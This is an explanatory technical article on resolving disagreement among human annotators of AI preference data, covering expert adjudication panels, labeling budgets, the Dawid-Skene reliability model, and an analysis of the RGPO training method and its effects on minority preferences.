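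The rule for when an expert decides has to suit the answer format. In one stage of *SafeTutors* (2026), a benchmark for AI tutoring systems, three workers labeled each item, and a senior researcher decided only when all three gave different answers. This happened on 152 of 3,600 items (4.2 percent). In a forced choice between two responses, three votes always produce a majority, so under the same rule no pair would ever reach the expert. The developer would need to send the expert every 2–1 split, or only those in which someone had a strong preference.

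In the third arrangement, a panel votes, discusses and votes again:

1. Each member judges every pair alone and writes down a reason.
2. The developer selects the pairs on which members differ.
3. Members read each other's reasons, without names, and can reply.
4. Each member votes again.
5. After a fixed number of rounds, the developer accepts the unanimous verdicts and marks the other pairs as unresolved.

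A panel can have as few as two people. In *Analyzing LLM Reasoning to Uncover Mental Health Stigma* (2026), two clinicians separately scored the severity of text passages, then discussed those on which their scores differed by more than one point. They usually agreed on a new score. When they didn't, the researchers kept both scores and averaged them. Averaging works for a severity scale, but two equally strong preferences in opposite directions average to a tie, and a DPO record needs one chosen and one rejected response.

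### What to record

Suppose that two of three panel members prefer response A to a question about medication, and the third notices that A recommends twice the maximum dose. After reading this, the other two change their votes. The developer should store more than the final label:

| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| First votes, with strength and pseudonym | A slightly better, A better, B much better |
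| Reasons, written before the discussion | "A recommends twice the maximum dose" |
| Final votes and verdict | 3–0 for B, after one round |
| Remaining dissent | none |

If the dataset recorded only the final 3–0 vote, nobody could tell this pair from one on which all three chose B from the start. The first votes also show how many people missed the dosage error, which matters for judging the labels on pairs that no expert checked.

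It also helps to record the kind of dispute. In the myeloma study, the haematologist sorted most disagreements into categories, including mistakes that would not change a clinical decision and different conclusions that would lead to different treatment. In a preference dataset, an expert could mark whether a judge missed an error, read the prompt differently or wanted a different kind of answer. The *SafeTutors* team kept a flag on 36 items whose labels were inconsistent across stages because they fitted more than one category, and removed 21 others whose questions were faulty.

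The panel's reasons can also help train annotators. In *Expert Discussions Improve Comprehension of Difficult Cases in Medical Image Assessment* (2020), ten non-specialist eye care professionals received feedback on cases they had labeled wrongly. Those who also saw the experts' discussions of the cases understood the reasons for the correct diagnosis significantly better.

### What experts catch

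*Beyond Majority Vote* (Cecil and Freedman, 2026) studied chatbot answers to medical questions about cystic fibrosis and children's infectious diseases. Medical professionals, students training for medical careers and AI researchers first checked the answers section by section. They disagreed on 402 of the 1,741 sections that contained claims. When they agreed, they almost always found no error, and they unanimously found an error in only six sections.

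The researchers added 432 sections to those 402 disputes for adjudication: 389 that only GPT-5 had flagged when asked to look for errors, 35 in which everyone had missed an error the researchers had tried to plant, and eight that the annotators had flagged but the model had not. Medical experts and professional fact-checkers reviewed all 834 sections and judged that most contained errors.

A typical first-pass annotator found only 21 percent of the errors, as judged by the medical experts. When an annotator did report an error, the experts agreed 87 percent of the time. The annotators' mistakes were therefore mostly missed errors, which a majority vote could not correct. GPT-5 found 71 percent of the errors, but that figure overstates its performance because its findings helped choose which sections the experts would review.

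The first-pass annotators included medical professionals, who also missed most of the errors. Besides their expertise, the adjudicators had the advantage of reading sections that someone had already flagged, with comments on what might be wrong. An expert who reads a pair without this help may miss the same errors as everyone else. A developer can therefore collect possible errors from the annotators' justifications and from a language model before asking an expert to compare two responses.

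Overall ratings hid many of the errors. Most answers that had at least three sections and received the highest average rating for overall accuracy contained an error in at least one section. Annotators who compare whole responses for a preference dataset face a similar problem.

### Experts and crowdworkers in MultiPref

In MultiPref, experts and crowdworkers judged the same response pairs, and Jha's AI judges agreed more often with the crowdworkers. This agreement doesn't show which group was right. To find out, a developer would need to check some of the disputed pairs independently, for example by running the code or looking up the facts.

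*When Rubrics Do Not Decide* analyzes individual annotators' ratings on MultiPref's three criteria, and the analysis suggests what an adjudicator should look at. The researchers tested a strict rule on 2,707 overall choices. Under this rule, a response wins only if it is better on at least one criterion and worse on none.

The rule contradicted an annotator's choice in 16 cases (0.6 percent) when it used that annotator's own ratings, and in 780 cases (28.8 percent) when it used the average ratings of the other three people instead. The gap was similar when it used just one other person's ratings.

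In these cases, annotators disagreed less about how to weigh the criteria than about how the responses performed on them. The near-perfect match with people's own ratings may be partly due to people rating responses to fit the choice they had already made. The rule also gives no verdict when one response is more helpful and the other more truthful, so the result excludes most real trade-offs. Still, an adjudicator can more easily resolve "is response A truthful?" than "which response is better?", because an expert can look up the answer to a question of fact.

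### How often experts disagree

For HealthBench, a 2025 OpenAI benchmark for medical answers, physicians judged whether chatbot responses met written criteria. In *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, Borgohain and Mariathas (2026) analysed 60,896 of these judgments, made by 186 physicians on 29,511 combinations of a prompt, a response and a criterion. The physicians disagreed on 22.5 percent of these combinations.

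The physicians agreed 77.5 percent of the time, which looks high, but they decided that the response met the criterion 77 percent of the time. Two people who each said yes that often at random would agree on about 65 percent of cases. If every case had exactly two physicians, as 94 percent did, kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, would be roughly 0.36. Borgohain and Mariathas also cite the 55 to 75 percent agreement between physicians in the original HealthBench paper. That range is probably lower than 77.5 percent because its measure gives "met" and "not met" equal weight.

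Most of the variation in the physicians' yes-or-no answers depended on the particular case. Differences between physicians explained only 2.4 percent of it, and removing the votes of seven outliers reduced disagreement by 0.06 percentage points, so a few unusually harsh or lenient physicians did not cause the disagreement. No physician judged the same case twice, so the data can't show how much of the case-dependent variation was simple inconsistency.

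Missing information made a clear difference. A separate group decision by physicians had labeled some prompts as lacking context or ambiguously worded, and others as involving medical questions that are truly uncertain:

| Type of prompt | Cases on which physicians disagreed |
|---|---|
| No uncertainty | 13.2% |
| Only medical uncertainty | 13.4% |
| Missing context or ambiguous wording | 28.0% |

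Physicians may easily agree on a medically uncertain question because they all recognize that a good answer should admit the uncertainty. If a patient asks whether it is safe to take "this" with their other medicine and names neither drug, one physician may want the chatbot to ask for details while another accepts general advice. Adding the missing context to a prompt may therefore reduce disagreement more than asking another physician. But labels for these two kinds of uncertainty explained only about 3 percent of the variation in disagreement, so most disputes would remain.

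In Cecil and Freedman's study, two medical experts separately reviewed the same 114 sections and gave the same verdict on 81 percent. Krippendorff's alpha was only 0.05, because they judged nearly every section to be wrong and would have agreed about 80 percent of the time by chance. Pairs of fact-checkers agreed on 67 percent of 203 sections, and experts agreed with fact-checkers 73 percent of the time. These sections came from a pool of suspicious cases, so agreement on an ordinary sample could be quite different.

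In HelpSteer3-Preference, specialists agreed with each other about as much as generalists did. Weighted kappa was 0.894 for STEM and 0.897 for Code, compared with 0.896 for the General part. All three were computed after the same filtering, which hides most disagreement, and the specialists may have judged harder pairs. Qualified annotators may still produce better labels, but agreement statistics can't show that.

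### What discussion can resolve

Schaekermann, Beaton and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding Expert Disagreement in Medical Data Analysis through Structured Adjudication*, studied panels of sleep technologists, who classify recordings of sleeping patients into five stages. They divided 36 technologists into 12 panels of three and gave each panel one patient's recording. Together, the panels classified 10,349 windows of 30 seconds.

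The members first worked alone. They then took turns reviewing the disputed windows, one turn each, on their own schedules. They saw the others' votes and reasons under pseudonyms, and had to cite at least one of 36 rules from the classification guidelines for every decision.

The panels initially disagreed on 4,543 windows (44 percent). Three rounds of the procedure settled 63 percent of these disagreements, leaving 1,667 windows in dispute. Full agreement rose from 56 to 84 percent of all windows.

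Disputes were most likely to persist when members disagreed about whether the recording showed a particular feature, such as the slow brain waves of deep sleep. Part of that result is circular, because members had to cite a rule for their verdict, and two people who still disagreed about the sleep stage would usually cite rules about different features. The result can still help a developer see what is blocking agreement. If two panel members differ over whether a response contains a false claim, they can check the claim. If they agree on what each response contains and still prefer different responses, more discussion probably won't help.

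The study can't show that the settled labels were more accurate, because there was no independent correct answer to compare them with. It also had no comparison group that took a second look without seeing the others' votes, so some members may have changed their minds because they reread the material or because they followed the group. Adjudication significantly reduced the share of sleep that the panels classified as REM (the stage with rapid eye movements). A developer should check for similar systematic shifts, such as panels choosing the longer response more often after discussion.

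Sleep technologists also had detailed rules to argue from. A panel deciding whether a poem is moving has much less guidance and would probably settle fewer disputes.

### Group pressure, seniority and shared training

Schaekermann and colleagues first tried face-to-face discussion with three technologists. Members sometimes joked about each other's grading style or background, and the discussion sometimes favoured the most dominant member or the one who seemed most expert. A video call with a moderator had similar problems. The team then moved to written comments under pseudonyms, which also removed the need to schedule a meeting.

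A panel that defers to its senior member loses the benefit of having several judges. If three experts are each right 80 percent of the time and err independently, a majority vote is right about 90 percent of the time, but always adopting the senior member's view lowers that to 80 percent. Every final vote would then be 3–0, and the members' frequent disagreements would appear only in their first votes.

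Written comments can also mislead. Some of Cecil and Freedman's medical experts found no error in a section at first, then changed their minds after reading comments from annotators or GPT-5. Cecil and Freedman wanted the comments to help, but warn that a convincing comment may be wrong. To limit this risk, their procedure records each expert's judgment before and after they read the comments.

If a single adjudicator settles every disputed pair, the labels don't show how often another adjudicator would have disagreed. Having a second adjudicator judge some of those pairs without seeing the first verdict shows how much the labels depend on who decided them.

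Experts with the same training can share blind spots. When panel members in the sleep study had different levels of experience, the odds of initial disagreement were about twice as high, and the odds that a dispute would remain unresolved were about 1.8 times as high. Less experienced members may have made more mistakes, or people with similar backgrounds may have learned the same habits. Each panel had only one recording, so differences between recordings could also explain part of the result. Whatever the cause, a panel of similar people will agree more easily, whether or not it is right.

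A developer can look for panel members who trained at different institutions or work for different vendors, though that may make discussion harder. *Judgment Sieve* (2023) notes that successful deliberation can depend on training people to argue well and grouping compatible people.

### A budget for 1,000 pairs

Suppose that a developer has 1,000 pairs and that an expert vote costs five times as much as a crowd vote. Five crowd votes on every pair cost 5,000 units. Alternatively, the developer could collect three crowd votes on every pair and send the disputed ones to an expert. If annotators dispute 39 percent of pairs, the cost is

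$$1{,}000 \times 3 + 390 \times 5 = 4{,}950.$$

One expert vote on every pair also costs 5,000 units. If a panel of three experts judges each pair and votes again on 39 percent of them, the same budget will cover only about 240 pairs.

The 39 percent is MultiPref's share of diverging pairs, which excludes splits with only slight preferences. If each annotator is right 70 percent of the time, three votes will split on 63 percent of pairs, and adjudication will cost 6,150. At a 39 percent split rate, adjudication is cheaper than five crowd votes only if an expert vote costs less than about 5.1 crowd votes.

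The best option for labeling depends on why the crowd disagrees. The table shows the share of correct labels under two assumptions, with an expert who is right 90 percent of the time. In both cases, three crowd votes split on about 38 or 39 percent of pairs.

| Arrangement | Crowd annotators are right 85% of the time on every pair | Crowd annotators guess on 40% of pairs and are right 95% of the time on the rest |
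|---|---|---|
| Five crowd votes | 97% | 80% |
| Three crowd votes, expert on disputes | 96% | 91% |
| One expert on every pair | 90% | 90% |

When mistakes are spread evenly across pairs, two more crowd votes are slightly better than an expert, who would need to be right about 94 percent of the time on disputed pairs to match them. When crowd workers guess on some pairs because they lack the knowledge, adjudication is much better, and an expert who is right more than 61 percent of the time is worth the money. Developers can find out which case they are in by having an expert judge a small sample of disputed pairs before spending the whole budget.

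Adjudication misses errors on which the crowd agrees. Under the second assumption, all three annotators guess wrong on 5 percent of the pairs. The expert never sees these pairs, which account for more than half of the remaining wrong labels. Cecil and Freedman's results suggest that such errors can be common, so some of the budget should go to checking unanimous pairs. About 8 percent of the unanimous pairs in this example have the wrong label, so an expert who checks 100 at random, at a cost of 500 units, should find around eight errors.

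### When an expert's opinion should count for more

Experts are most useful when one response contains an error that most people wouldn't notice. A programmer can find a security flaw in code that runs correctly, and a pharmacist can spot a dangerous combination of drugs. In these cases, the expert is judging a fact about the response that another expert can check.

On matters of taste, an expert's label records only one person's preference. If 55 percent of users prefer the short answer, and experts' tastes are split the same way, a single expert has a 55 percent chance of choosing it. A majority of five crowdworkers, hired for the same price, would choose it slightly more often. If specialists tend to prefer more detail than the people who will use the model, their labels will train it to give more detail than those people want.

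Experts' training does not settle disputes over values either. According to Borgohain and Mariathas, HealthBench attributes some of the physicians' disagreement to differences in risk tolerance and communication style. Two physicians can agree on how likely a headache is to be serious and still disagree about whether a chatbot should tell the patient to go to hospital. A veterinarian can identify which methods of disciplining a pet cause injury, but has no special authority on whether an assistant should list them for a user who asks.

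Many pairs raise questions of both correctness and preference. A developer can first ask the expert adjudicator whether either response contains an important error, and for evidence of it, and then ask which response is better. If an error determines which response is better, the expert's verdict can replace the crowd's. Otherwise, the expert's preference should be added to the original votes as one more vote.

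## Statistical models that weigh annotators by reliability

A majority vote counts a careful annotator and a careless one equally. A developer who can't afford an expert for every dispute can instead estimate each annotator's reliability from the votes themselves and give more weight to the votes of the more reliable ones. One dissenter with a strong record can then outweigh two other annotators.

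The standard method comes from medicine. Dawid and Skene (1979) developed it in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm* to estimate how often clinicians made mistakes in patient records when the patient's "true" response was unknown.

### The Dawid-Skene model

Suppose that annotators compare responses A and B and may also call a tie. The model assumes that each pair $i$ has one true verdict $T_i$, which nobody observes. Each annotator $j$ has an error table, whose entries give the chance of each vote for each true verdict:

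$$C^{(j)}_{tk} = P(\text{annotator } j \text{ votes } k \mid T_i = t).$$

The rows are the true verdicts and the columns are the votes. An annotator who never makes mistakes has 1 in every diagonal cell, and one who avoids choosing a winner has large values in the tie column. The model also uses the prevalence $\phi_t$, the share of all pairs whose true verdict is $t$.

If these numbers are known, Bayes's rule gives the probability of each verdict after the votes are in:

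$$\gamma_{it} = \frac{\phi_t \prod_{j} C^{(j)}_{t,\,y_{ij}}}{\sum_{t'} \phi_{t'} \prod_{j} C^{(j)}_{t',\,y_{ij}}},$$

where $y_{ij}$ is annotator $j$'s vote on pair $i$ and the products cover everyone who judged the pair.

Take three annotators who are right 90, 60 and 60 percent of the time, and leave out ties. The first votes for A and the other two for B. If A and B are equally likely to be better before anyone votes, then

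$$P(\text{A} \mid \text{votes}) = \frac{0.5 \times 0.9 \times 0.4 \times 0.4}{0.5 \times 0.9 \times 0.4 \times 0.4 + 0.5 \times 0.1 \times 0.6 \times 0.6} = \frac{0.072}{0.090} = 0.8.$$

Majority rule would make B the chosen response, but the model makes it A. The result depends heavily on the first annotator's estimated accuracy. If that person is right only 70 percent of the time, the probability of A falls to 0.51.

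If each annotator has a single accuracy $p$, the model combines their judgments as a weighted vote, in which each vote has weight $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$. The weight is 2.20 for an accuracy of 0.9 and 0.41 for 0.6, so one annotator at 0.9 slightly outweighs five at 0.6. An annotator who guesses has weight 0, and one who is usually wrong has a negative weight, so their vote for A is evidence for B.

A full error table can also correct for an annotator's bias toward one label. *The Benefits of a Model of Annotation* (Passonneau and Carpenter, 2014) gives an example with two labels, in which label 2 is correct for 80 percent of items. Two annotators choose label 1 and a third chooses label 2, yet the probability that label 1 is correct is only 0.11. This is partly because label 1 is rare. But even if the two labels were equally common, the probability would be 0.34, because the first two annotators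 often choose label 1 when label 2 is correct, while the third rarely misses a true label 1.

In preference data, A and B usually only mark which response came first. The table can therefore reveal that an annotator favours the response on the left, but not that they favour longer responses, since the longer response is sometimes A and sometimes B.

### Estimating reliability without an answer key

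The developer knows neither the true verdicts nor the error tables. Dawid and Skene's procedure, the expectation-maximization (EM) algorithm, estimates each from the other:

1. Guess the verdicts, for example by using each pair's vote shares as the first values of $\gamma_{it}$.
2. Re-estimate the tables and the prevalence as if those guesses were correct:

$$C^{(j)}_{tk} \leftarrow \frac{\sum_{i} \gamma_{it}\,\mathbb{1}(y_{ij} = k)}{\sum_{i} \gamma_{it}}, \qquad \phi_t \leftarrow \frac{1}{N}\sum_i \gamma_{it}.$$

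3. Recalculate $\gamma_{it}$ with the new tables.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers stop changing.

In step 2, the sums for the table cover the pairs that annotator $j$ judged, $N$ is the number of pairs, and $\mathbb{1}$ is 1 if the vote was $k$ and 0 otherwise. The new entry is the share of $k$ votes among the pairs whose true verdict is probably $t$. No round lowers the probability of the observed votes, but the procedure can stop at a local optimum.

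Reliability leaves a trace in how often people agree. Two annotators with accuracies $p_1$ and $p_2$ who err independently agree more often than they disagree by $(2p_1 - 1)(2p_2 - 1)$. In the earlier example, the accurate annotator would agree with each of the others on 58 percent of pairs, while those two would agree with each other on 52 percent. The gaps between agreement and disagreement are 0.16, 0.16 and 0.04, and the accurate annotator's accuracy follows from

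$$2p_1 - 1 = \sqrt{\frac{0.16 \times 0.16}{0.04}} = 0.8, \qquad p_1 = 0.9.$$

Telling 52 percent from the 50 percent that guessing would produce takes thousands of shared pairs, so weak annotators are hard to measure.

The calculation also assumes that annotators make errors independently, so that once the true label is fixed, one annotator's answer does not help predict another's. *Crowdsourcing via Pairwise Co-occurrences* (2019) identifies this as the model's key assumption. When several annotators choose the same confident but wrong response, their agreement leads the model to raise its estimate of their accuracy.

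The votes alone also can't show which way round the true labels should be, because the votes would be just as probable if every true label were reversed and every accuracy $p$ became $1-p$. Gao and Zhou (2013), in *Minimax Optimal Convergence Rates for Estimating Ground Truth from Crowdsourced Labels*, resolve this by assuming that annotators are right more than half the time on average.

Gao and Zhou also compared the model with majority voting. When most annotators guess, majority voting can keep making mistakes even as more people vote, while the model's error rate shrinks exponentially. For example, suppose two annotators in a group of seven are always right and the other five choose between the two responses at random. A majority vote is right 81 percent of the time, but a model that has learned which two are reliable is always right. However, majority voting is more robust when the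 model's assumptions are false.

### Adding reliability to the Bradley-Terry model

Reliability can also enter the Bradley-Terry model, where the chance of preferring a response depends on the score difference $d = r(x, \text{A}) - r(x, \text{B})$. Shejole, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Finding the Signal in the Spam*, compare several versions, including these two:

$$P_j(\text{A} \succ \text{B}) = \eta_j\,\sigma(d) + (1-\eta_j)\,\sigma(-d) \qquad\text{or}\qquad P_j(\text{A} \succ \text{B}) = \sigma(\rho_j d).$$

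In the first model, Crowd-BT, annotator $j$ follows the shared scores with probability $\eta_j$ and their reverse otherwise, so an annotator with $\eta_j = 0.8$ gets even an obvious comparison wrong about 20 percent of the time. In the second, an annotator with a low positive $\rho_j$ chooses almost at random in close comparisons but still usually gets obvious ones right. An annotator with $\rho_j = 0$ guesses every time.

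In tests by Shejole and colleagues, modelling reliability added little on real data. On 250,249 judgments of which of two faces was older, the plain Bradley-Terry model ordered 79.01 percent of the pairs correctly and the best reliability model 79.21 percent. The makers of that dataset had already removed workers who failed test questions, so there was less carelessness to correct. On a smaller dataset about the difficulty of reading passages, the best reliability model scored 70.02 percent and the plain model 68.04 percent. The gap widened substantially when the researchers added simulated careless or hostile workers, who made up as much as 44 percent of the workforce.

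Models that estimate a score for each item along with each annotator's reliability suit collections in which people compare the same items repeatedly. Each face in the age dataset appeared in about 55 comparisons on average. A response in MultiPref appears in only one pair with four votes, which is far too few to estimate both its score and the annotators' reliability. A reward model could use the text to share information between pairs, but DPO has no reward model. Dawid-Skene is easier to use before DPO because it only has to estimate a verdict for each pair.

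### Annotators with few votes

An annotator who has judged only three pairs and matched the model's estimated verdict on all three gets an estimated accuracy of 100 percent. The formula for $\gamma_{it}$ then gives probability 0 to any verdict that contradicts this annotator's vote, however the others voted. Gao and Zhou note that the algorithm can also get stuck, because an estimate that reaches 0 or 1 never changes again, so they keep every estimate slightly above 0 and below 1.

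A more informative remedy is to start each annotator with some imaginary votes. Pullin, Gurrin and Vukcevic (2023), in *Statistical Models for Repeated Categorical Ratings*, describe software whose default settings are roughly equivalent to eight earlier votes per true label, 60 percent of them correct. Applied to a single accuracy per annotator, this gives:

| Votes that match the probable verdict | Raw accuracy | With eight imaginary votes |
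|---|---|---|
| 3 of 3 | 100% | 71% |
| 0 of 3 | 0% | 44% |
| 150 of 184 | 82% | 81% |

The imaginary votes barely affect an annotator with 184 real votes, about the average in MultiPref. Pullin and colleagues also describe a hierarchical version, which learns the typical error table from all annotators and pulls the estimated tables of those with few votes towards it.

With three possible verdicts, each annotator's error table has six numbers to estimate. An annotator with 25 judgments, roughly the average in HelpSteer3-Preference, provides about four per number, and fewer for the tie row if ties are rare. With so little data, a developer could instead estimate a single accuracy for each annotator.

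If each pair has only one vote, there is no agreement to learn from. *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) instead compares each label with the preference of the model being trained. It gives full weight to labels that match and adjusts only those that don't. In tests where 10 to 30 percent of labels were flipped, the trained model's answers beat those of a model trained with DPO on the clean labels. However, random flips are easier to detect than a person's consistent preference, and a label that doesn't match the model's preference may come from someone whose tastes the rest of the data doesn't represent.

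### Reliability-Guided Preference Optimization

Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, applied the Dawid-Skene model to DPO and called the result Reliability-Guided Preference Optimization (RGPO). They tested it on MultiPref and on HelpSteer2's individual ratings, using only the judgments of helpfulness. The method has four steps:

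1. Convert each judgment to a vote for A, a vote for B or a tie.
2. Run the EM algorithm with three possible verdicts and take the most probable verdict for each pair.
3. Remove the pairs whose most probable verdict is a tie.
4. Train with DPO on the rest, multiplying each pair's loss by a weight that depends on how far reliable annotators agreed.

(The paper's formulas assign +1 to response B in one place and to response A in another, so anyone reimplementing the method should check the direction of the votes.)

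Annotator $j$'s reliability score $q_j$ is the average of the three diagonal entries in that person's error table, so annotators who avoid calling ties lose influence. Someone who is right on 90 percent of the pairs with a clear winner but never calls a tie scores $(0.9 + 0.9 + 0)/3 = 0.6$, while someone who is right 70 percent of the time on every kind of pair scores 0.7.

To weight pair $i$, the method leaves out the tie votes and calculates A's share of the remaining reliability, $P_i$. It then measures the uncertainty with binary entropy, which is 1 for an even split and 0 for a unanimous vote:

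$$H_i = -P_i \log_2 P_i - (1-P_i)\log_2(1-P_i), \qquad s_i = 1 - H_i, \qquad w_i = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(1 + \tanh\frac{s_i}{\lambda}\right).$$

The constant $\lambda$ is 1 by default, and the loss for the pair becomes $-w_i \log \sigma(z_i)$. If all annotators are equally reliable, the weights are:

| Vote split | Agreement $s_i$ | Weight $w_i$ |
|---|---|---|
| 5–0 | 1.00 | 0.88 |
| 4–1 | 0.28 | 0.64 |
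| 3–1 | 0.19 | 0.59 |
| 3–2 | 0.03 | 0.51 |
| 2–2 | 0.00 | 0.50 |

The weight on a contentious pair never falls below 0.5, whatever the value of $\lambda$, although Huang and colleagues describe it as minimal. A 3–2 pair gets 58 percent of the weight of a unanimous one. In two of their own examples, RGPO still assigned a winner when the annotators split evenly. Four MultiPref annotators divided 2–2 over advice on keeping food warm, and five HelpSteer2 annotators divided 2–2, with one tie, over a piece of fiction.

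The weight also uses reliability differently from the label. In the example of annotators at 0.9, 0.6 and 0.6 who vote A, B and B, Bayes's rule gives A a probability of 0.8. If those accuracies were the reliability scores, A's share $P_i$ would be 0.9/2.1, or 43 percent, so B would have slightly more support in the weighting step. Entropy doesn't depend on which response has more support, so the pair would still enter training with A as the winner, at a weight of 0.51. A lower weight makes the pair push the model less strongly in the same direction, whereas a soft label would change the target.

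### Results on MultiPref and HelpSteer2

Huang and colleagues trained two open models, Meta's Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and compared RGPO with DPO on labels that weighted all annotators equally, with tied pairs left out. They used two benchmarks, AlpacaEval 2 (805 prompts) and Arena-Hard (500 difficult prompts), which measure how often the trained model's answers beat those of an older GPT-4 model. AlpacaEval 2 also has a length-controlled win rate, which corrects for the advantage of long answers.

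| Model and data | Training | AlpacaEval, raw | AlpacaEval, length-controlled | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | none | 31.61 | 30.28 | 36.90 |
| Llama-3-8B, MultiPref | DPO | 39.51 | 35.55 | 43.70 |
| Llama-3-8B, MultiPref | DPO with RGPO | 40.74 | 38.30 | 46.60 |
| Llama-3-8B, HelpSteer2 | DPO | 28.95 | 28.78 | 35.00 |
| Llama-3-8B, HelpSteer2 | DPO with RGPO | 29.40 | 31.82 | 36.70 |
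| Qwen2.5-7B | none | 43.28 | 49.12 | 74.40 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, MultiPref | DPO | 49.73 | 50.82 | 78.20 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, MultiPref | DPO with RGPO | 51.17 | 51.95 | 77.10 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, HelpSteer2 | DPO | 40.31 | 44.34 | 74.80 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, HelpSteer2 | DPO with RGPO | 39.83 | 46.42 | 76.90 |

For Llama-3-8B on MultiPref, RGPO raised the length-controlled win rate by 2.75 points and the Arena-Hard win rate by 2.9. Huang and colleagues mark both gains as statistically significant, along with the two length-controlled gains on HelpSteer2. The other eight comparisons in the DPO rows are not significant, and RGPO lowered the score in two of them. The HelpSteer2 results are less impressive because both models scored worse on AlpacaEval after ordinary DPO than before any preference training. RGPO recovered some of the loss, but Qwen's scores stayed below their starting point.

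The researchers also added RGPO to SimPO and to IPO, another method related to DPO. The largest gains came with SimPO, whose results on HelpSteer2 had been very poor. With IPO, Qwen again got slightly worse on two measures.

Because HelpSteer2's public data doesn't identify the annotators, Huang and colleagues used the order in which the ratings are listed instead, so "annotator 1" is whoever comes first in each pair's list. This reduces roughly 1,000 annotators to six. They defend the substitution by noting that the six positions have different scoring patterns and that RGPO improved results. But with an average of 3.4 votes per pair, the later positions exist only for some pairs, and those pairs may differ from the rest. The method therefore probably did not learn the reliability of individual people from HelpSteer2.

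All the models had at most 8 billion parameters, and the researchers trained them with LoRA, which adjusts a small set of added weights instead of the whole network. Nobody has yet shown that the gains carry over to larger models or to training all the weights.

### Where the gain came from

Huang and colleagues removed each half of the method in turn, using Llama-3-8B and MultiPref:

| Training | AlpacaEval, length-controlled | Arena-Hard |
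|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DPO | 35.55 | 43.70 |
| Weights only, with the ordinary labels | 35.77 | 42.50 |
| Dawid-Skene labels only, without weights | 37.48 | 45.40 |
| Both | 38.30 | 46.60 |

The Dawid-Skene labels account for most of the improvement. The weights did almost nothing with the ordinary labels, and their contribution to the full method is doubtful. The researchers tried six values of $\lambda$ between 0.5 and 3, and the Arena-Hard scores varied without a pattern (44.4, 46.6, 44.3, 46.2, 45.3 and 45.2). Averaged over the six, the full method scored 37.4 on length-controlled AlpacaEval and 45.3 on Arena-Hard, the same as the Dawid-Skene labels without weights. Every value of $\lambda$ beat ordinary DPO on both benchmarks, so the full method probably does improve on it, but the gain looks closer to 2 points than 3.

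The researchers also tried using $s_i$ as the weight, which gives a 3–2 pair 3 percent of the influence of a unanimous one. The length-controlled score was 35.54, no better than ordinary DPO's. On this evidence, nearly ignoring disputed pairs did not help once the labels had been cleaned.

The new labels also changed how many pairs were left. Ties rose from 12 to 29 percent of MultiPref and from 12 to 32 percent of HelpSteer2, because the model tends to put pairs on which people disagree in the hidden tie category, even when nobody called them equal. Suppose that 30 percent of pairs are truly tied, and that A and B are each better in 35 percent. When one response is better, annotators vote for it 75 percent of the time, for the worse response 10 percent and for a tie 15 percent. When a pair is truly tied, they vote for A 35 percent of the time, for B 35 percent and for a tie 30 percent. A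 pair with votes of A, A, B and tie is then most likely a tie, with a probability of 54 percent, although a simple count would pick A.

RGPO therefore trained on about 7,400 MultiPref pairs, compared with about 9,200 for ordinary DPO. The paper reports that RGPO shortened each epoch (one pass through the data) by 19 percent and attributes this to RGPO's focus on high-quality signals, but the number of pairs also fell by 19 percent.

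Some of the improvement may come from discarding disputed pairs rather than from knowing who is reliable. Huang and colleagues tested another filter, which dropped votes that annotators had marked as unsure or as guesses. It did less well (36.08 and 45.20), but it removed only 4 percent of the votes. A fairer test would weight every annotator equally and use the raw vote splits to discard as many pairs as RGPO does.

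### When there is no single true preference

The Dawid-Skene model makes sense if every pair has a true verdict that annotators are trying to report. If annotators want different things, the algorithm still estimates a "true" verdict for each pair and scores everyone against it.

Suppose that five annotators judge the same 100 pairs. On 70 pairs, all five prefer the same response. On the other 30, the responses differ mainly in length, and three annotators always prefer the long one while two always prefer the short one. Nobody makes a mistake. The EM algorithm, starting from the vote shares, goes as follows:

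| Round | Estimated accuracy of the three | Estimated accuracy of the two | Probability that the long response is better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | none yet | none yet | 0.60 |
| 1 | 0.88 | 0.82 | 0.95 |
| 2 | 0.985 | 0.715 | above 0.999 |

The estimated reliabilities settle at 1.00 for the three judges in the majority and 0.70 for the other two. The model has turned a 3–2 majority into near certainty and scored two consistent judges as if they were careless. With these scores, RGPO would give the 30 disputed pairs a weight of 0.55, barely above the 0.51 of an unweighted 3–2 split. All 30 would enter training with the long response as the winner.

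The effect is worse when different people judge each pair. If 40 percent of annotators prefer short answers, they outnumber the others among three randomly chosen judges on 35 percent of contested pairs, so the short response wins a majority vote on those pairs. Once the model estimates accuracies of about 0.99 for the larger group and 0.75 for the smaller one, a single vote from the larger group outweighs two from the smaller one. The short response then wins only when all three judges prefer it, which happens on 6 percent of contested pairs. Weighing annotators by reliability can therefore remove more of a minority's influence than simple voting does.

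The same arithmetic applies when most annotators miss a factual error. If three annotators believe a confidently stated error and two check it and find that it's wrong, the two who checked get the lower score. This could easily happen with medical answers like those in Cecil and Freedman's study, where the typical annotator missed most of the errors.

Huang and colleagues anticipate part of this objection, writing that the hidden preference is "not intended to force a single objectively correct answer" and serves as a statistical summary of conflicting votes. This describes the estimate fairly, but the method uses it as more than a summary, because it lowers the reliability of every annotator who departs from it and passes the winner to DPO as a hard label. They also claim that annotators who judged many ambiguous pairs are not penalised unfairly. The tie category partly protects these annotators,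 but the model doesn't measure how difficult each pair is, so those who received harder pairs will generally still score lower.

*NUTMEG* (Ivey, Gauch and Jurgens, 2025) measured the problem by simulating 150 annotators, 80 percent in a majority group and 20 percent in a minority group, who gave five votes on each of 500 items. As the two groups truly disagreed on more items, majority voting, Dawid-Skene and three related models still recovered the majority's opinion but got the minority's wrong more often.

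Their alternative gives each item a separate true label for each group and gives each annotator a single reliability score, so an annotator who agrees with their own group keeps a good score. It recovered both groups' opinions with little loss in the majority's accuracy. Its reliability estimates correlated at 0.81 with the true values, compared with 0.58 for MACE, a related model that assumes one true label per item.

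The simulation makes the same assumptions as the model, which favours the model. The model also needs to know which group each annotator belongs to, from a survey or voting behaviour, and it needs votes from each group. With five votes per item and a minority of 20 percent, about a third of the items would have no minority vote. Ivey and colleagues found that the minority's labels were less accurate for a similar reason.

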